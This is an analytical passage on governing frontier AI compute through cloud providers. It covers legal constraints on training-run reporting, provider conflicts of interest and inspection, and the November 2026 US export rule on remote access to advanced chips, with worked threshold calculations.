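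This supports the decision in "Governing Through the Cloud" to rely on billing and technical data. The paper's argument from European data protection law is less useful here, because US companies can invoke the Fourth Amendment themselves. Metadata also can't always be clearly separated from content, and Heim and colleagues concede that some technical metadata could expose details of a customer's data. They hope that future rules will consider training data, model design and the use of people's voices or images. A provider that checked those things would again face what Lu considers the greatest legal risk.

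The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are more willing to accept a duty to disclose plain facts, such as the date of a training run and the amount of compute it used. But under the 2024 proposal, a model was reportable only if it had capabilities that could assist malicious cyber activity. Lu argues that deciding this would require a subjective judgement and that the requirement could face stricter review in court.

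Lu thinks that forcing a provider to build a way around its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional as compelled speech. The law on this is also unsettled. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but it got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved the dispute. The white paper would have customers prove facts about a workload through confidential computing, and does not call for a back door. Lu also recommends technology that reveals only whether a customer has complied.

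The safest US law would therefore define a reportable run by its size and leave judgements about danger to the regulator. Lu acknowledges, however, that the information that is easiest to collect lawfully may be of little help in judging how dangerous a model is.

### Cost and breadth

The most controversial part of the 2024 proposal was the identity check for all foreign customers, even those renting a single small server. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, had criticised the idea in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, the objections were that it would do little against cyber attacks, would intrude on privacy and would make US providers less competitive. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* describes similar complaints from companies. Some argued that honest AI developers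 would move to non-US providers, and that further checks would be an undue expense given existing security measures. Some wanted Commerce to abandon the disclosure requirements.

Heim and colleagues would apply their scheme only to the few customers working at frontier scale, and they did not defend the broad check. This narrower scope answers much of the objection about cost. But it leaves room for structuring, in which a customer splits work among small accounts. Even if all the accounts were at one provider, that provider would have to connect them without ever having properly identified their owners.

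Feldgoise and Dohmen would have kept the opposite half of the proposal. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, a submission from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they called customer identification an important step despite its limitations, but urged Commerce to delay the monitoring of AI models until allies adopted matching rules. The disagreement is partly about what the rule is for. A hacker may need only a cheap server, so a rule against cyber attacks has to reach small customers, while a rule about frontier training can ignore nearly all of them. Commerce put both into one proposal, which exposed the AI provisions to objections about a burden they did not require.

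### When the provider has a stake in the developer

A provider that reports a large customer risks losing that customer's business. This conflict of interest is stronger when the provider owns part of the developer, and when they are the same company, there is no independent party. Heim and colleagues warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in these cases. Their examples were Google, which builds data centres for its own AI, and the partnerships that OpenAI and Anthropic had with their providers.

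A provider that rents compute to a developer is not necessarily independent of it, even if the provider owns no shares in the company. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, still buys a great deal of compute from others, which preserves a role for outside providers. But a supplier counting on a share of commitments that large has a strong reason to keep the customer's training on schedule.

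The most direct remedy in "Governing Through the Cloud" is inspection. Government inspectors could visit a data centre without warning and compare its chips, power use and records with what the company had reported. A registry of chip sales would help them find unreported machines. Inspection suits in-house facilities because it does not rely on a second company to report problems. However, inspectors would need to understand large clusters, and an occasional visit could miss a run that started afterwards. Regulators would therefore still want continuous readings from instruments that the company could not alter.

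Whistleblowers could reveal what an inspector would struggle to find, such as an instruction to falsify a log. California's SB 53 now protects some of them, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a frontier developer's data centre and notices an undeclared training run may fall outside that definition. Staff at a separate cloud company are not employees of the developer. A scheme that relied on providers would need to protect both groups.

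Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing the providers themselves. A licence could require a provider to be sufficiently independent of its customers, and a provider that broke the rules could lose the right to operate or to buy advanced chips. The threat of losing these rights gives a regulator more leverage than a fine, which a very large company can absorb. The threat of closure is less convincing against a hyperscaler, because closing it would also cut off hospitals, banks and government departments that use its ordinary cloud services. A regulator could more credibly threaten to suspend the hyperscaler's permission to host frontier training, or to refuse it new chips, while leaving the rest of its business alone.

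## Renting out computing power instead of exporting chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. For most of that time, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still legally use them remotely, in a data centre in another country. "Governing Through the Cloud" mentions this gap only briefly. Heim and Egan discussed it fully in a comment they sent to the Commerce Department in December 2023. They advised against closing the gap completely, because they thought a rented chip was much easier to control than an exported one.

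### Four kinds of control

"Governing Through the Cloud" compares exporting chips with renting out computing power on four points. The first is the country where the technology ends up. A government can decide where a chip goes first, but it has little control over resale and can only punish a violation if it discovers one. A cloud provider can refuse customers from a particular country if it checks who they are.

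The second is the end user. The exporter's control ends at the sale, whereas a provider can keep checking a customer's identity throughout the rental. The third is the end use. Nobody can monitor what an exported chip is doing, although researchers are trying to build such controls into the hardware. A provider at least knows how much compute a customer is using, which indicates the scale of the project. Finally, a government may want to change the terms later. An exported chip keeps working however relations between the two countries change, but a provider can reduce or end a customer's access at any time.

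Exported chips also accumulate. A few advanced chips would add little to what China already has, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster. A customer that rents computing power has no chips when the contract ends, although it keeps any model it has trained.

Heim and Egan recommended a narrow restriction under which US providers would refuse to supply compute above 10^26 operations to organisations on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. Other Chinese customers could continue to rent. They argued that a blanket ban would reduce US providers' business, encourage China to develop its own technology and send customers to countries with looser rules. They also thought that the models of 2023 had not yet shown risks serious enough to justify a ban. US developers would probably build the next generation first,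 so the government would learn of new dangers early and could quickly cut off more customers.

For use below the threshold, they wanted Commerce to collect figures every six months on how much compute US providers were renting to each region. A sharp rise in small Chinese contracts might mean that a developer was splitting up a large training run, or that Chinese companies were sending smaller jobs abroad to free their own chips for training.

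### What Chinese companies rented

By 2026, Chinese companies were renting restricted chips abroad on a very large scale. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

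Malaysia has been the centre of this trade. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware that Aolani Cloud has there, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. ByteDance also reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the business of another data centre company, DayOne.

These cases are the main argument for closing the gap. A company that can rent enough chips can train the same model it would have trained on chips it owned, so an export ban changes who owns the hardware but does little to limit what the company can train. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Renting alone accounts for a smaller share, but the combined figure suggests that controls on direct exports were missing a great deal.

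The four comparisons assume, as Heim and Egan did, that US providers control the chips. But Megaspeed's chips left US control before they were offered for rent, and no US rule treated the company as a compute provider. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even so, the US government had to ask a chip maker to count the chips, so it did not have the close control that the comment attributed to renting.

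According to Parekh, Nvidia itself had asked partners that rented out its chips abroad to cap their share of Chinese customers. The cap varied between 30% and 49%. It limited how much the partners depended on Chinese customers, but a large enough partner could still rent a frontier-scale cluster to one of those customers.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to a new rule

US officials had long treated renting out computing power as different from exporting chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014. To limit renting, the government would have to change that position, get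 a new law from Congress, or control the chips on their way to the data centre.

The Biden administration focused on the chips. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. Licensing would have given officials a chance to ask who would use the chips. The rule's official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models and updated a scheme for approving data centres as trusted recipients.

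After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Replacing it took 18 months. Parekh cites a former Biden official who argues that the decision not to enforce the rule mattered more than any sale of chips to China, because Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand imported about $80 billion of AI chips in 2026.

Meanwhile, direct sales became easier in January 2026, when BIS began to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, less than a third of the number of Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported.

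Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export-control law. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the House of Representatives has passed the bill. In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues, 2026), from the same firm, listed it among the legislation still to come. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

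### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced AI chips by controlling where the chips go. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export such a chip, re-export it, or transfer it within a foreign country if the company has "knowledge" that the chip is going to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain customers.

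A cloud company in Norway, for example, might order 2,000 H100s and plan to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Under the rule, a customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea. The Singapore subsidiary is restricted because its parent is headquartered in China.

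Compute becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). This is the US measure of chip power, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit calculations:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The 1,000 chips in the example come to about 15.8 million, so the seller needs a licence. If the Norwegian company rented out only 600, the total would be about 9.5 million and this part of the rule would not apply.

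The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. At the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, 760 H100s running for 90 days would perform:

760 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

That is a fiftieth of 10^26, which these chips would need more than 12 years to reach. With a newer chip, fewer chips would be allowed, but the permitted computing power would stay about the same because TPP already accounts for speed.

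A provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between linked data centres, which are networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If the Norwegian company rented out 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, it would exceed the limit. Unlinked sites appear to count separately, so a Chinese company might be able to rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers. It would struggle to train one model on all of them but could easily use them for inference.

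It is less clear whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster refers to the compute that a data centre provides to "companies", and Wiley to the compute it provides to "an entity". If the limit applies to all restricted customers combined, several small Chinese customers could together take a data centre over the threshold.

The "knowledge" test applies at the time of the transaction, and awareness of a high probability is enough to meet it, as in the 2024 proposal on reporting training runs. That standard could discourage sellers from looking closely at their customers. But the November rule also requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A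 seller that avoids asking questions would have trouble meeting that requirement.

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If the Norwegian company first rented out 600 chips and later wanted to rent out 1,000, it would need a licence for the change, even if it had not been a party to the original export. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would mainly affect their supply of new chips.

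According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use are exempt. This brings back the problem of workload classification, because someone has to establish that a cluster rented for recommending products is not training a language model, and billing records cannot show that.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt, subject to monthly reports.

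### How the rule compares with the 2023 advice

| | Heim and Egan's advice | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted customers | Organisations on the Entity List | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations in total | 12,000,000 TPP of capacity, about 760 H100s |
| Main point of control | The US provider's service | The export, re-export or transfer of chips |

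Like the comment, the rule reflects the idea that large-scale access matters most and that a regulator needs to know who is behind a customer. It covers far more customers than the comment recommended, because a Chinese company no longer has to be on a list to be covered. This is close to the country-wide restriction that Heim and Egan opposed, although a company can still apply for a licence.

Their opposition was conditional, however. They wrote that the US could restrict more customers once AI posed significant risks, and that a shift of developers from US providers to less regulated places might justify "a more muscular export control approach". The growth of data centres in Malaysia for Chinese customers at least resembles that shift. The rule goes against their advice for 2023, but someone could use their reasoning to defend its wider scope in 2026.

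The low threshold is harder to defend that way. BIS says the restrictions are meant to undermine restricted companies' ability to train advanced models, but 760 chips cannot train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. The limit also applies to customers who only run finished models. The low threshold does make it harder to assemble a large amount of compute from small contracts, but the comment proposed monitoring those contracts and tightening the rules if a worrying pattern appeared.

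The history of the rule also weakens the claim that controls on renting are easy to adjust. Although a provider can close an account in minutes, the government took 18 months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and then gave existing services another 90 days, during which customers could go on training models.

Data centres inside the United States remain an exception. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that Chinese companies could still legally build them and use them from abroad. This is consistent with export rules, since the chips never leave the country. It also fits the argument for keeping foreign customers on US infrastructure, where the government can intervene more easily. But US providers have no general duty to identify those customers, because Commerce never completed its 2024 proposal to require this.

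### Reactions from industry and analysts

The effects went beyond Chinese customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) uses the research firm's figures to put the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. Most of this is early press reporting, and the losses could shrink if BIS grants licences quickly.

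SemiAnalysis had defended remote access shortly before the rule came out. Patel and colleagues argued that it sent profits to US companies, let the US monitor Chinese developers and cut them off almost instantly, and made China slightly less motivated to use its own chips. They still supported some restrictions and thought something like the AI Diffusion Rule made the most sense. Their claim about monitoring seems too strong for a provider like Megaspeed, whose chips Nvidia had trouble finding.

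AIAIAI.FYI reports that the firm also thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep inference abroad. This is close to one of the patterns that the 2023 comment recommended Commerce watch for. Overseas rental would then still help Chinese companies train models, because it would free up chips in China.

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites key issues for companies to raise, and describes some of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) assertions about the legality of earlier rentals as "contestable". The rule took effect before any public consultation, but companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, so BIS could still change it. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS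 rule that was not written by BIS".

### If customers move to laxer countries

A customer that fails a US provider's checks can look for a provider elsewhere. Heim and Egan thought this would happen slowly. US companies owned most of the world's large data centres, and customers often prefer one nearby for speed and to comply with laws on where data may be kept. In the longer term, they expected strict rules in one country to drive customers away. US providers might also transfer their overseas data centres to foreign companies that the rules did not cover.

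The November rule partly avoids this problem because it applies to US chips wherever they are. It covers a Norwegian provider that uses them, even if the provider has no US owner. The rule has much less effect on a provider that uses chips made without controlled US technology, and customers can also turn to smugglers.

The two researchers wanted the US to agree common rules with countries that had many data centres, including the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore. They had already noticed that Singapore accounted for a surprising 15% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2023. Three years later, BIS listed Singapore as having a high risk of diversion. A partner country would need to show what happened to the chips after they arrived.

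"Governing Through the Cloud" suggests the Financial Action Task Force as a model for this. The Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its members examine one another's laws and enforcement, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. It cannot pass laws, but banks are more cautious about business with a listed country, which gives that country a reason to improve. A similar body for compute could set a common threshold and identity checks, and send inspectors to see whether providers were applying them.

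Countries would also need a reason to join, and the other remedy is to give them one by making access to advanced chips depend on adequate oversight of the companies that rent the chips out. Heim and Egan accepted that the threat of withholding chips could bring some countries and companies into a scheme, but thought it would work best with goodwill and a shared purpose. The November rule relies more on the threat. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. According to Parekh, Malaysia has said it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. How long such pressure works depends on whether buyers have an alternative to US chips, and Beijing is already pushing Chinese companies towards chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.
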